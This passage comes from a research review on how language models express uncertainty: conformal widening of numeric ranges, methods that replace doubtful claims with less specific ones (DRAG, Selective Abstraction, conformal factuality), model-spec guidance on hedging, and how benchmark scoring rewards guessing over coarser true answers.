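The researchers found better evidence that models' written ranges understate their uncertainty when they built ranges for GPT-4o-mini from the probabilities it gave to each possible next piece of text. At the 99% level, these ranges contained the true value 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the ranges the model wrote out. The model's probabilities therefore reflected possibilities that its written ranges left out. This supports the general idea that models neglect the tails, but it doesn't show that the model works from a random slice of the possibilities.

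The results from Bahaj and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the theory that a model draws on only a slice of its beliefs when it writes a range. If GPT-4o-mini's full beliefs are well calibrated, as the theory requires, its 60% ranges should be right at most 60% of the time, and less if it draws on only a slice. They were right 69% of the time on general knowledge. Both sets of results fit a simpler explanation, that the model writes a range of a normal-looking size and the requested percentage has little effect. It may have learned that size from people. When Yaniv and Foster asked volunteers for 95% ranges, only 43% of the ranges contained the right answer.

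Under this theory, asking many times and combining the answers would help, because different slices would cover different parts of the distribution. Epstein and colleagues prove that this would work if the theory were true, but their experiments don't test it. Bahaj and colleagues tried something similar, combining three ranges from GPT-4o-mini into one that ran from the lowest end to the highest. This raised the hit rate on general knowledge from 68% to 76%, though any method that widens ranges would raise the hit rate. Asking the model to look at its earlier ranges and propose a better one lowered the hit rate to 59%.

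### Correcting ranges with past errors

Conformal prediction is a way to widen ranges by the right amount without knowing why they are too narrow. Suppose a garage uses an assistant to estimate repair costs, and has 19 past jobs for which it knows both the assistant's 90% range and the final bill. The method works like this:

1. For each past job, work out how far the bill was outside the range. If it was inside, count its distance from the nearest end as a negative number.
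2. Sort these 19 numbers from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply the desired confidence by one more than the number of jobs, and round up. Here that is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so take the 18th number in the list.
4. Move both ends of every new range outwards by that amount. If the number is negative, the ranges were too wide and the ends move inwards.

Suppose 11 of the 19 bills were inside their ranges, and the other eight were outside by $10, $30, $40, $60, $90, $120, $150 and $400. Counting the 11 as $0, the 18th number from smallest to largest is $150. If the assistant now estimates $1,000 to $1,400 to repair the car that will be worth $1,500, widening the range by $150 at each end gives $850 to $1,550. The repair looked worthwhile under the first range, but under the corrected one it could cost more than the car will be worth.

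The method works if nothing sets the new job apart from the old ones, because its error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places when the errors of all 20 jobs are ranked from lowest to highest. The chance that it is among the lowest 18 is 18/20, or 90%, and in those cases the corrected range contains the bill. The 90% chance holds however bad the assistant's original ranges were, but worse ranges need more widening.

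Epstein and colleagues used 500 FermiEval questions to work out the correction and another 500 to test it. The corrected 99% ranges contained the true value about 99% of the time. The 54% fall in interval score reported in the paper's summary matches the figure for GPT-4o-mini at the 99% level (from 238 to 109). The average fall across the three models was 59% for 99% ranges, 28% for 95% ranges and 25% for 90% ranges. The score penalises width, so these falls mean that the better coverage more than made up for the wider ranges.

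Adding the same amount to every range makes no sense when the answers differ greatly in size. Adding the garage's $150 on each side would turn an estimate of $50 to $70 for new wiper blades into a range from below zero to $220. Hobor and colleagues avoid this by stretching each range in proportion to its width. Their hit rates came close to 95% for most groups of questions, but the new ranges are 4 to 10 times as wide as the old ones, because they report multipliers of 2 to 5 and their formula applies the multiplier to the full width on each side of the estimate. A range of 30% to 36% would become 21% to 45% with a multiplier of 2, and 3% to 63% with a multiplier of 5.

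### What the correction can't do

Conformal prediction needs past questions of the same kind with known answers. A garage or a calorie-counting app can collect them, but a general chatbot usually can't, because one user asks about a boiler and the next about the population of Paraguay. The past questions also have to stay relevant. If the price of parts jumps or the garage switches to a different AI model, the old errors no longer show how far off the next estimate might be.

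A higher confidence level requires more past questions. A 90% range needs at least 9, a 95% range 19 and a 99% range 99, because with fewer, the number needed in step 3 would be beyond the end of the list. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 for their 95% ranges, but 15 is slightly too few for the guarantee to hold.

The guarantee also holds only on average across all jobs. Suppose that 80% of the garage's jobs are routine and 20% involve rare cars. If the corrected ranges contained every routine bill but only half of the bills for rare cars, the overall hit rate would still be 90%, but owners of rare cars couldn't rely on that figure. The garage could correct the two groups separately if it had enough past jobs in each.

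The hit rate also depends on which past questions happen to be chosen. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) applies the method to multiple-choice questions, where it produces a set of possible answers instead of a range. With a 90% target, a single random split of the questions could give a hit rate anywhere from about 86% to 94%. Researchers have also adapted the method to longer text, to choose which claims to weaken or remove.

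### Ranges taken directly from records

An assistant that can find past cases may not need the model's own range. If the garage has bills for 19 similar repairs, the next bill has a 90% chance of falling between the cheapest and the most expensive of them. This is because, when all 20 bills are ranked by cost, the new one is equally likely to take any place, and 18 of the 20 places are between the lowest and highest past bills. With n past bills, the chance is (n − 1)/(n + 1), so 9 bills give 80% and 39 give 95%.

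A range based on past repairs will often be wider than one that accounts for the details of the job, but the owner can see where it came from. If the assistant says "The last 19 repairs like this cost between $650 and $1,900", the owner can check that against the records or ask why one cost $1,900. If the assistant is relying only on its own judgement, it should say so, as in "I'd guess $1,000 to $1,400, but I haven't seen any bills for this repair, so it could easily cost more".

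## Replacing uncertain details with less specific claims

Backing off means replacing an uncertain claim with a less specific claim that it implies. It is useful for facts that aren't numbers, which can't be given as a range. For example, a model that is unsure whether a chemist studied at Uppsala or Lund can say that the chemist studied at a Swedish university.

Suppose a well-calibrated model is 40% sure that a university is Uppsala and 90% sure that it is in Sweden. Over 100 questions like this one, naming the university would give 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones, while naming the country would give 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Saying "I don't know" would avoid the errors but give no information. The country is enough for someone deciding which country's archives to search, but someone who wants to write to the university would be better served by "a Swedish university, possibly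 Uppsala", which they can check with one email.

Sometimes the assistant only has to drop a word or two. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard said the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first" pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which was wrong by nearly two decades. As Goren and colleagues point out, the claim would have been true without those two words.

The less specific claim has to follow from the original, and it's easy to get this wrong with negative statements. "She studied at Uppsala" implies "she studied in Sweden", but "she never studied at Uppsala" doesn't imply "she never studied in Sweden".

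### Deleting the weakest claims

An early method removed doubtful claims instead of rewording them. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 answers a question and splits its answer into separate claims.
2. It answers the same question five more times. A claim's score is the number of those answers that also contain it.
3. The program deletes every claim that scores below a threshold.
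4. GPT-4 joins the remaining claims into a new text.

The researchers set the threshold using conformal prediction, the same method that widened the garage's ranges. They take a set of answers that people have already checked and find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim from each one. They then pick a threshold high enough to do this for, say, 80% of those answers.

For short biographies, the share of replies with no false claims rose from under a third to about 80%, but the replies lost about half their claims. For questions people had typed into Google, the share rose from 78% to 93%, and the replies lost about a quarter of their claims. The researchers checked only 50 replies of each kind, and the share with no false claims typically varied by about 9 percentage points depending on which replies they used to set the threshold.

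GPT-4's original biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy gives a full birth date in 1942 and a birthplace, Toronto. The edited version omits both. Mohri and Hashimoto's theory allows for coarser wording, such as "born in the 1940s", but their program can only keep a claim or delete it.

Deleting uncertain claims can remove much of a reply because a single false claim makes the whole reply count as wrong. If a reply has 25 claims whose errors are independent, each claim must have about a 99.1% chance of being true for the reply to have an 80% chance of containing no false claims (0.8^(1/25) ≈ 0.991). *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the method on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, with the same 80% target. The method deleted 81% of the correct claims and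 left fewer than five claims per reply on average.

The 80% also held only on average. The share of error-free replies was 65% for artworks and 88% for films. Rubashevskii and colleagues' own method adjusts the threshold to each question, which brought the share to between 78% and 81% for all eight topics. But it deleted about as many correct claims as before, so better thresholds alone don't prevent that loss.

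### Keeping what several answers share

Yona and colleagues take the coarser claim from the model's own answers. Their method, DRAG (short for "decoding with response aggregation"), has two steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness.
2. A second prompt asks what the answers have in common. If they share nothing meaningful, the output is "I don't know".

More samples or more randomness produce more varied answers, and so a coarser result.

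The researchers compared DRAG with prompts that let the model abstain, using PaLM 2-M, a Google model from 2023. Both approaches cut wrong answers from 50% to between 35% and 37%. With abstention, the model declined to answer about 20% of the questions and gave a correct but coarse answer to 5%. With DRAG, it declined 7% and gave a correct but coarse answer to 20%. The model could partly answer many of the questions it would otherwise have declined.

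By subtraction, DRAG also lowered the share of questions answered correctly at the finest level from roughly 45% to 37%, so some users lost a detail that the model had right. Abstention lowered it by about as much. One reason DRAG loses correct details is that a single stray sample can make its answer coarser. If four samples give Vienna and the fifth gives Graz, the answer becomes "Austria". Ellinger and Groh's rule is less sensitive to stray samples because it needs only 16 of 20 to agree.

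With DRAG, accuracy held up on questions about obscure people and things, while the accuracy of exact answers fell steeply. Yona and colleagues conclude that models do know less specific facts about these subjects. This is probably partly true but, as they acknowledge, a model can also guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name, and a user who knows the name could make the same guess.

### Rewriting claims to reach a target accuracy

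DRAG has no way to ask for a particular accuracy. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, add one. For the question "When did Brexit happen?", their procedure works like this:

1. The model answers the question 100 times.
2. A stronger model, GPT-4o, lists the distinct answers, and the program counts how many times each came up.
3. The program starts a set with the most common answer, such as "2020", and adds the answers closest to it in meaning. "2019" joins before "2016", even if 2016 came up more often, because neighbouring answers are easier to describe together.
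4. As the set grows, GPT-4o writes claims that fit every answer inside it and none outside.
5. Using questions with known answers, the researchers work out how many of the 100 answers a set must cover for the claims to reach the target accuracy.

In step 4, GPT-4o tended to ignore answers it could identify as wrong, so the prompt presents them as the beliefs of someone who may be mistaken. In the prompt's example, someone thinks the best footballer ever was Pelé, Maradona or Messi, but not Ronaldo, Zidane or Cruyff. The less specific claim is that the best footballer came from South America.

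Jiang and colleagues tested the procedure on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. On SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, accuracy rose as the claims covered more of the sampled answers. The researchers set the level of coarseness using half of the questions, and on the other half, accuracy stayed within the guaranteed limits at each target they tried. They found the same pattern on 4,289 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Simply telling Llama to be less specific worked worse. It often replaced a name with "someone" or "something", and the results didn't match the confidence they had asked for.

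The paper also reports that the small model beat GPT-4o on SimpleQA, where GPT-4o scores 38.2%, but the two were graded differently. GPT-4o's score counts answers at the level of detail the test requires, while the grader for the small model accepted any true generalisation. The grader's instructions count "Somebody wrote it" as a consistent answer to the question of who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. The experiments therefore show that the method can control accuracy, but give little evidence of how useful the answers are.

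Jiang and colleagues trained a version of Llama on their examples to rewrite claims directly, but some of its rewrites were useless. At a moderate confidence level, it appropriately changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "born in the year 1994". At a higher level, it wrote that Díaz was born on "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which gives no useful information and doesn't follow from the original claim.

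### Selective Abstraction

Goren and colleagues' method, Selective Abstraction, is the most developed version for long replies. A biography may contain 50 claims, some safe and some doubtful, so the method treats each one separately:

1. **Split.** The model writes its reply as usual and then breaks it into claims with one fact each.
2. **Score.** The model gives each claim a confidence from 0 to 100, with a short reason.
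3. **Build a ladder.** For each claim below the threshold, the model writes a series of coarser claims. Each must follow from the one before and change only one detail. The last rung is no claim at all.
4. **Score the ladder.** The model rates each rung. The prompt includes the original claim's confidence and explains that coarser claims should score at least as high.
5. **Choose.** The program takes the finest rung whose confidence is above the threshold. If there isn't one, it drops the claim.
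6. **Rebuild.** The model writes a new text from the chosen claims only.

One ladder in the paper's prompt goes from "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, Poland" to "born in Poland" to "born in Europe". Suppose a model's confidence in these claims is 60%, 88% and 97%, respectively. With a threshold of 85%, the reply would be "born in Poland", and with a threshold of 95% it would be "born in Europe".

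The steps mostly work as intended. The researchers checked 582 rungs by hand, and 96.2% were less specific than the rung before and followed from it. According to three passes of GPT-5.6 Sol over 500 rebuilt replies, the last step fully preserved about 96% of the chosen claims and distorted 0.2%.

### Measuring how much information is left

To compare methods fairly, Goren and colleagues needed to measure how much each one removes. Their measure asks how many things of the same kind a claim could be true of:

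information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) ÷ log(number of that kind)

They take the counts from Wikidata, a public database, which had entries for 12,352,844 people. Of these, 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England:

- "born in London": 1 − log(20,313) ÷ log(12,352,844) ≈ 0.39
- "born in England": 1 − log(135,340) ÷ log(12,352,844) ≈ 0.28

The claim "X is a person" scores 0 because it fits everyone. Retained information is the edited reply's total score divided by the original's. Replacing "London" with "England" retains about 70% of that claim's information.

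The measure is rough for single claims because Wikidata covers famous people and places much better than others. The researchers had an AI agent with web access estimate the same counts for 500 claims. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.75 but differed by 0.135 on average, more than the difference between the scores for London and England. Averages over thousands of claims should be more reliable, provided the errors don't favour one method.

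### How well Selective Abstraction works

The experiments tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and four open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss (120b and 20b) and Qwen3 Thinking (30B and 4B). The prompts were 183 requests for biographies from FactScore and 76 prompts from LongFact, which asks for detailed answers on 38 subjects. A separate AI agent searched Wikipedia for support for each claim. Claims without support counted as errors, including true ones that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

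Goren and colleagues compared their method with seven others:

- deleting low-confidence claims
- asking the model to revise its whole reply
- asking it to revise each doubtful claim separately
- asking it to revise the whole reply several times
- asking it to answer at a suitable level of detail from the start
- DRAG, adapted to long replies
- chain-of-verification, in which the model checks its own draft

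For methods with an adjustable threshold, the researchers plotted the error rate against retained information and measured the area under the curve. Compared with deletion, Selective Abstraction reduced this area by an average of 20.68% on FactScore and 13.24% on LongFact. It did better with all five models, with the largest reduction, 35.61%, on GPT-5.2's biographies. This makes sense because deleting "born in Warsaw" also removes "born in Poland", which the model may be sure of.

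The ladder itself accounts for less of the benefit. It reduced the area by only 7.13% on FactScore and 8.28% on LongFact compared with letting the model freely reword each doubtful claim, and free rewording was slightly better in one of the ten comparisons. An assistant could therefore get much of the gain from this simpler process. Asking for a suitable level of detail from the start is even simpler, but for the same amount of retained information, its error rate was 12 percentage points higher on FactScore and 10 points higher on LongFact.

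Selective Abstraction also makes replies slower. In a small test with ten biographies, it raised the average time per reply from 109 to 281 seconds for gpt-oss-120b and from 8.5 to 80 seconds for gpt-oss-20b.

A lower error rate doesn't guarantee a more useful reply, so the researchers also compared 100 pairs of original and edited replies. GPT-5.6 Sol judged each pair three times without knowing which was which, taking the perspective of the person who had asked. The majority verdicts were:

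| Model that wrote the reply | Edited reply preferred | Tie | Original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| All | 58 | 21 | 21 |

One person also judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the majority verdict on 25.

The result for GPT-5.2 matters most for current assistants, because GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of the five models and newer ones have overtaken it. In many of the pairs where its original reply won, the original had more detail, and the two versions were about equally correct or contained the same error. With only 20 pairs, the evidence is weak, but it suggests that routinely backing off could make a strong model's replies worse. It would be better to back off only in replies that contain serious doubts.

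### Specificity control for agents

An agent that searches for documents or calls tools can judge its claims against what it found, instead of relying on its own confidence. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, designed a method for this, called compositional selective specificity. Each claim in a draft has just three possible outcomes:

1. If the evidence supports the original claim strongly enough, keep it.
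2. Otherwise, if the evidence supports a single coarser version strongly enough, use that.
3. Otherwise, leave the claim out.

In one example, a draft states where and in what year countries signed an agreement. The evidence supports the place, Geneva, but not the year, so the edited answer leaves out the year.

The researchers choose the two thresholds using separate data. They pick the pair with the highest utility that keeps unsupported claims below 10%, with a margin for chance. Utility is the average score over all claims, where a supported original claim scores 1, a supported but less specific claim 0.6, an omitted claim 0 and an unsupported claim −1.

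Their main test used GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts, which contained 11,705 claims:

| Method | Claims left | Share supported | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Keep or drop each whole answer | 7,365 | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Delete weak claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Back off, with fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 0.852 |
| Back off, with chosen thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |
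| Back off, with perfect knowledge of support | 11,056 | 100% | 0.936 |

Backing off with chosen thresholds is the best practical method, but it beats deletion by only 0.011. The margin is small because the method replaced few claims with coarser versions. The published totals imply about 260 replacements, or 2% of all claims. Even perfect knowledge of which claims were supported would have led to only about 250. The original answers contained about 900 unsupported claims, so the evidence supported the coarser version in little more than a quarter of those cases. Trying several progressively coarser versions of each claim might have saved more of them.

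The thresholds mattered more than whether the method made uncertain claims less specific or deleted them. With fixed thresholds, the method made about 2,100 claims less specific, most of them unnecessarily, and its utility was barely higher than that of the original answers.

The value of 0.6 for a coarser claim is arbitrary, but the ranking doesn't depend on it much. With the same thresholds, backing off would still beat deletion if a coarser claim scored only 0.1. A bigger problem is that every coarser claim gets the same credit, so "signed in Geneva" and "signed somewhere in Europe" would both score 0.6.

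Huang and colleagues also suggest that the rest of the system could use these decisions. For example, if the system removes the year from a claim, the agent could search again or ask a person. This is often the best response when the user needs the missing detail, because making a claim less specific shows where the evidence is weak but doesn't strengthen it.

### When the model is confident and wrong

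Selective Abstraction doesn't change claims with high confidence scores, so it leaves in any errors that score highly. For gpt-oss-120b, a randomly chosen correct claim had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one 74% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Two alternatives based on the model's word probabilities did worse.

The scores were also much too high. In the ten-biography test, Wikipedia didn't support 64% of the claims left in gpt-oss-120b's replies at a threshold of 80. If the model's confidence had been well calibrated, fewer than 20% would have been wrong. A developer therefore can't set the threshold to 80 and expect 80% accuracy.

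Goren and colleagues choose the threshold from checked examples, again using conformal prediction. When they used 30% of the prompts for this, the error rate on the rest was close to the target on average. It was less close when they chose thresholds on LongFact and applied them to biographies.

Even a suitable threshold can't separate true claims from false ones if the model has ranked them badly. In gpt-oss-20b's biography of the film director George Cukor, the birth date was wrong, and a threshold of 75 changed it to "the 1890s", which is right. But the edited text still contained the false claim that Cukor died on 11 August 1993, aged 94. He died in January 1983, aged 83. Raising the threshold to 98 removed the false date but kept only 18% of the biography's information. The remaining text described Cukor as "an older adult" at the end of his life, and one in six of its claims still had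 no support.

Qwen3-4B wrote that the Oakland Raiders picked Darrius Heyward-Bey 14th in the 2009 NFL draft, but he was picked seventh. The error remained at a threshold of 99, even though the edited text had lost nearly three quarters of its information. A reader could reasonably assume that any exact number left in such a cautious text was reliable, so making other claims less specific can make a remaining error more convincing.

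### When the user needs the missing detail

The threshold in these methods reflects how many errors the developer will accept. It is the same for every claim, whatever the user wants to know.

Suppose a charity planning its own campaign asks an assistant about the Ice Bucket Challenge, in which people filmed themselves being drenched in iced water to raise money for research into the disease ALS. The charity mainly wants to know how much the challenge raised. Goren and colleagues show an answer from Qwen3-30B that originally gave $115 million in eight weeks and an additional $2.8 million during the 2010s. At a threshold of 90, the answer omits the $115 million and gives $2.8 million as the amount the campaign generated.

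The charity would get a total about 40 times too small, because the campaign actually raised about $115 million. The method had scored each amount separately, but the smaller one made sense only as an addition to the larger. Such errors may be rare. In ten biographies, the researchers found 114 cases where one claim depended on another for its meaning, and editing left only four of the dependent claims unclear. But that check looked for claims that had become hard to interpret, so it could miss one like "$2.8 million", which seems clear but is easily mistaken for the total.

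For the charity, a good less specific claim would have been "more than $100 million." If the model wasn't sure of that either, it should have said it didn't know the total, or given the figure with a warning.

How confident the assistant should be before stating a detail depends on how much the detail would help the user if right and harm them if wrong. If a correct detail has a benefit of g and a wrong one does a harm of c, compared with leaving it out, then stating it helps on average when the probability that it is right exceeds c ÷ (c + g). Suppose the charity will check the figure before using it, so that a correct figure has a benefit of 4 and a wrong one does a harm of 1. The assistant should then give the figure, marked as uncertain, if it is more than 20% sure of it. In a passing remark about which celebrities took part, a correct name might have a benefit of 1 and a wrong one a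 harm of 9, so the assistant should give a name only if it is more than 90% sure of it.

The information measure has the same limitation. "England" counts as retaining 70% of what "London" conveys, even for someone who needs to know which city's records to search.

### Vagueness that makes a weak system look reliable

Huang and colleagues warn that people could misuse less specific claims to make weak systems look trustworthy just because their answers are vague. A system that makes only safe, empty statements has an error rate of zero. They recommend reporting how many claims have support, along with how much detail remains and how much of that detail has support.

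One edited reply in Goren and colleagues' examples is nearly empty in this way. A user says that a friend hasn't answered any messages for three days after a small argument. The original reply suggests that the friend may be upset, overwhelmed or busy. At a threshold of 75, the edited reply says that the friend "may be experiencing an emotion".

Yona and colleagues checked the coarse answers in their data set for trivial ones, meaning answers someone could give without knowing who the question was about. "Earth" is a trivial answer to "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" because it is true of everyone, but "England" is not trivial. If the most specific claim that passes the confidence threshold is trivial, the assistant should say "I don't know".

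Readers also need to know why an answer is vague. "She studied in Sweden" could mean that the assistant doesn't know the university or that it thought the name didn't matter. If the assistant writes "She studied in Sweden, but I'm not sure at which university", a user who needs the name knows to look it up.

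## Training and testing models to choose the right precision

Developers influence how precisely an assistant answers through the guidance they write for it, the examples they train it on and the tests they use to compare versions.

### What developers ask for

As a rule of thumb, the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) says the assistant should express uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and more explicitly when it is very unsure or a mistake could do serious harm. This rule depends on the user's decision, which most research on precision does not take into account. Both commuters in the travel-pass example have estimates that are uncertain by 40 trips, but only the one who expects 310 needs to know this, because the pass breaks even at 300.

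The advice on how to express doubt is less helpful. By default, the assistant should use phrases like "I think" or "it might be", and avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user or developer asks for them. That keeps chat readable and discourages made-up percentages. But "about 1 in 50 go missing" is more useful than "it might get lost" to someone deciding whether to insure a parcel, who may not think to ask for a number.

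OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

An answer that is correct but less precise has no clear place in this ranking. Suppose a user asks for Amelia Earhart's date of birth and the assistant answers "1897". If that counts as a confident right answer, it ranks as high as the full date, so the assistant never has a reason to add the day and month. If it counts as no answer, the assistant has no reason to give the year. OpenAI evidently doesn't object to less precise answers, though, since in the same part of the document it asks for round numbers or ranges when a quantity is uncertain.

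OpenAI's ranking of outcomes doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. An assistant that is 60% sure of an answer can either give it with a hedge or say nothing, which scores 0. If a hedged right answer gains 1 point and a hedged wrong one loses 1, hedging gains 0.2 points on average. If the wrong one loses 2, hedging loses 0.2 points on average. Both sets of values fit the ranking, so the ranking alone doesn't determine whether the assistant should hedge or say nothing.

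OpenAI published a larger revision on 29 October 2026, with guidance organised around five values, including honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this value includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and that the revision drops much of the detailed style guidance. Rules as specific as the one about percentages may therefore have changed, though Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in practice.

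The revision also adds a part on context, which covers using conversations and memories to understand what people want. An assistant would need that skill to work out what a number is for. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, asks Claude to be calibrated, which means acknowledging uncertainty when relevant and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. If Claude is not certain of the day, it should therefore not answer "24 July 1897" without a hedge. But "1897", "probably 24 July 1897" and "I don't know the exact date" could all match its confidence. The constitution's advice on helpfulness is more useful for choosing between them, because it asks Claude to consider the goals behind a request as well as its wording.

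Models don't always follow such guidance. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts, with GPT-5 Thinking grading each reply against the Model Spec. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The prompts cover 225 separate points, with fewer than three prompts per point on average, so the test is weak evidence of whether a model rounds numbers well. Any inconsistency in the guidance also carries over into the grading. The October 2025 version, for example, has a rule in favour of round numbers but approves an answer of 6,972,807 in its Paraguay example.

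### How grading rewards unsupported detail

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because tests reward it. Most of the popular tests they reviewed give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so guessing scores slightly higher on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses.

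The same marking discourages coarser answers. If a strict marker accepts only "24 July 1897", the answer "1897" earns nothing, so a model that can reliably give only the year has its best chance of scoring if it guesses the day and month.

SimpleQA is an improvement because it separates wrong answers from questions the model didn't attempt, but its grading instructions still favour detail. In one example, the question is how many citations a paper has, and the reference answer is "120k". An answer of "124k" counts as correct, even if the model invented the last digit. "More than 50k" is true but counts as not attempted, so it gets no more credit than declining to answer.

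Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance what a mistake will cost. The question would ask for an answer only if the model is more than, say, 75% confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, where t is the required confidence. At 75% the penalty is 3 points, and a model that is exactly 75% sure breaks even:

0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0

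This removes the reward for unsupported guesses. But if only the full date still counts as correct, a model that can reliably give only the year scores best by answering "I don't know", so the user doesn't learn the year.

A judge that compares whole replies can be told directly to reward detail. MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chat replies, uses a language model as its judge, and the judge's prompt lists "level of detail" among the things to consider. Even Ellinger and Groh, who aim to reduce unsupported detail, prefer the more precise of two correct answers in one of their comparisons. That rule would favour giving the full date to the teacher who is placing aviators on a timeline by decade.

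Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed, out of the questions it didn't answer correctly. This rate doesn't show how many of the wrong answers would have been right with less detail. A model that gave the right year but the wrong day needs different training from one that got the whole date wrong.

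### What a less precise answer should earn

Ellinger and Groh have a scoring rule that does give credit for the year. It starts from a period of 1,000 years and measures how much an answer narrows it down:

credit = log(1,000 ÷ years left open) ÷ log(1,000 × 365)

The second logarithm makes a correct day worth exactly 1. A wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0. The last column below, derived from these values, shows how confident a model must be for answering to be better than not answering.

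| Answer | Credit if correct | Confidence needed to beat silence |
|---|---|---|
| Century | 0.18 | 85% |
| Decade | 0.36 | 74% |
| Year | 0.54 | 65% |
| Month | 0.73 | 58% |
| Day | 1.00 | 50% |

Suppose a model is 95% sure of the year. Giving the year scores 0.95 × 0.54 − 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.46 on average. Giving the full date scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, where p is the model's confidence in the day. The full date scores higher only when p is above about 73%, so a model that is 70% sure of the day should leave it out.

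Oddly, under this rule a model that is 60% sure of the exact day should answer, while a model that can only name the year, with 60% confidence, should abstain. This is because a coarse answer earns less credit when right but incurs the same penalty when wrong. The penalty is also the same for naming the wrong century as for being one day out, although the wrong century would mislead most users far more.

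### Training a model to stop at the right level

Ellinger and Groh then tried to teach models this behaviour directly. Their main training questions were about when and where 1,640 famous people from a Wikipedia list were born and died. They made each model's training examples with their 16-out-of-20 rule, which keeps the most precise value that enough sampled replies support and falls back on "I don't know" if too few agree. A program rewrote the model's own replies to state that value, keeping the wording where it could. They then trained the model further on these examples, a step called fine-tuning.

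They added a small number of questions from GRANOLA-EQ, whose answers don't have fixed levels of precision like day, month and year. For these questions, they checked whether the model gave each correct answer a higher probability than 20 wrong answers of the same kind. They started with the least precise correct answer, moved to more precise ones until the model failed the check, and kept the last one that passed.

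A model trained this way answers once, while methods that edit replies after generation, such as DRAG and Selective Abstraction, need extra work for every reply. Its training examples also reflect what it knows. LFM, the smallest of the four models at 1.2 billion parameters, had 89 training questions with an exact day as the answer and 748 with "I don't know". Gemma 4, the largest at 31 billion, had 1,318 with an exact day and 105 with "I don't know".

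Ellinger and Groh report every model's average score twice, once with wrong answers at −1 and once with them at 0. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers, so it is possible to work out what each model did on people it hadn't seen in training:

| Model | Question | Right before | Wrong before | Right after | Wrong after | No answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | Dates | 14% | 86% | 56% | 14% | 30% |
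| Ministral 3 3B | Dates | 38% | 61% | 69% | 10% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Dates | 61% | 39% | 70% | 19% | 10% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Dates | 50% | 48% | 63% | 36% | 2% |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | Places | 31% | 65% | 48% | 8% | 44% |
| Ministral 3 3B | Places | 44% | 56% | 32% | 6% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Places | 40% | 59% | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Places | 59% | 40% | 61% | 39% | 0% |

The three smaller models made far fewer errors after training. Ministral's errors on places fell from 56% to 6%, but it also gave fewer right answers, because it now declined 62% of the questions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much an error matters. If wrong answers score 0 instead of −1, training lowered all four models' average scores for places and Qwen's for dates.

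Training on agreed values seems to have made the difference. In a control experiment, Ellinger and Groh trained LFM on single replies of its own, rewritten in the same way but without checking whether 20 replies agreed. Its accuracy on dates fell from 14% to 13%. When they trained it on agreed values for the same questions, its accuracy rose to 58%.

### Compared with a simple rule

A developer could skip the training and just cut every date to the year. This is the rule that gave Ministral 75% accuracy on dates, which is higher than the 69% it reached after training. Ellinger and Groh chose the best level for each model after seeing the test results, which gives the simple rule an advantage. For LFM's dates, the best level was the century. These are the average scores, with wrong answers at −1:

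| Model | Question | Original | Best fixed level | DRAG | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | Dates | −0.74 | 0.03 | −0.36 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Dates | −0.24 | 0.15 | −0.33 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Dates | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Dates | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | Places | −0.34 | −0.08 | −0.35 | 0.10 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Places | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
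| Qwen3.5 9B | Places | −0.19 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
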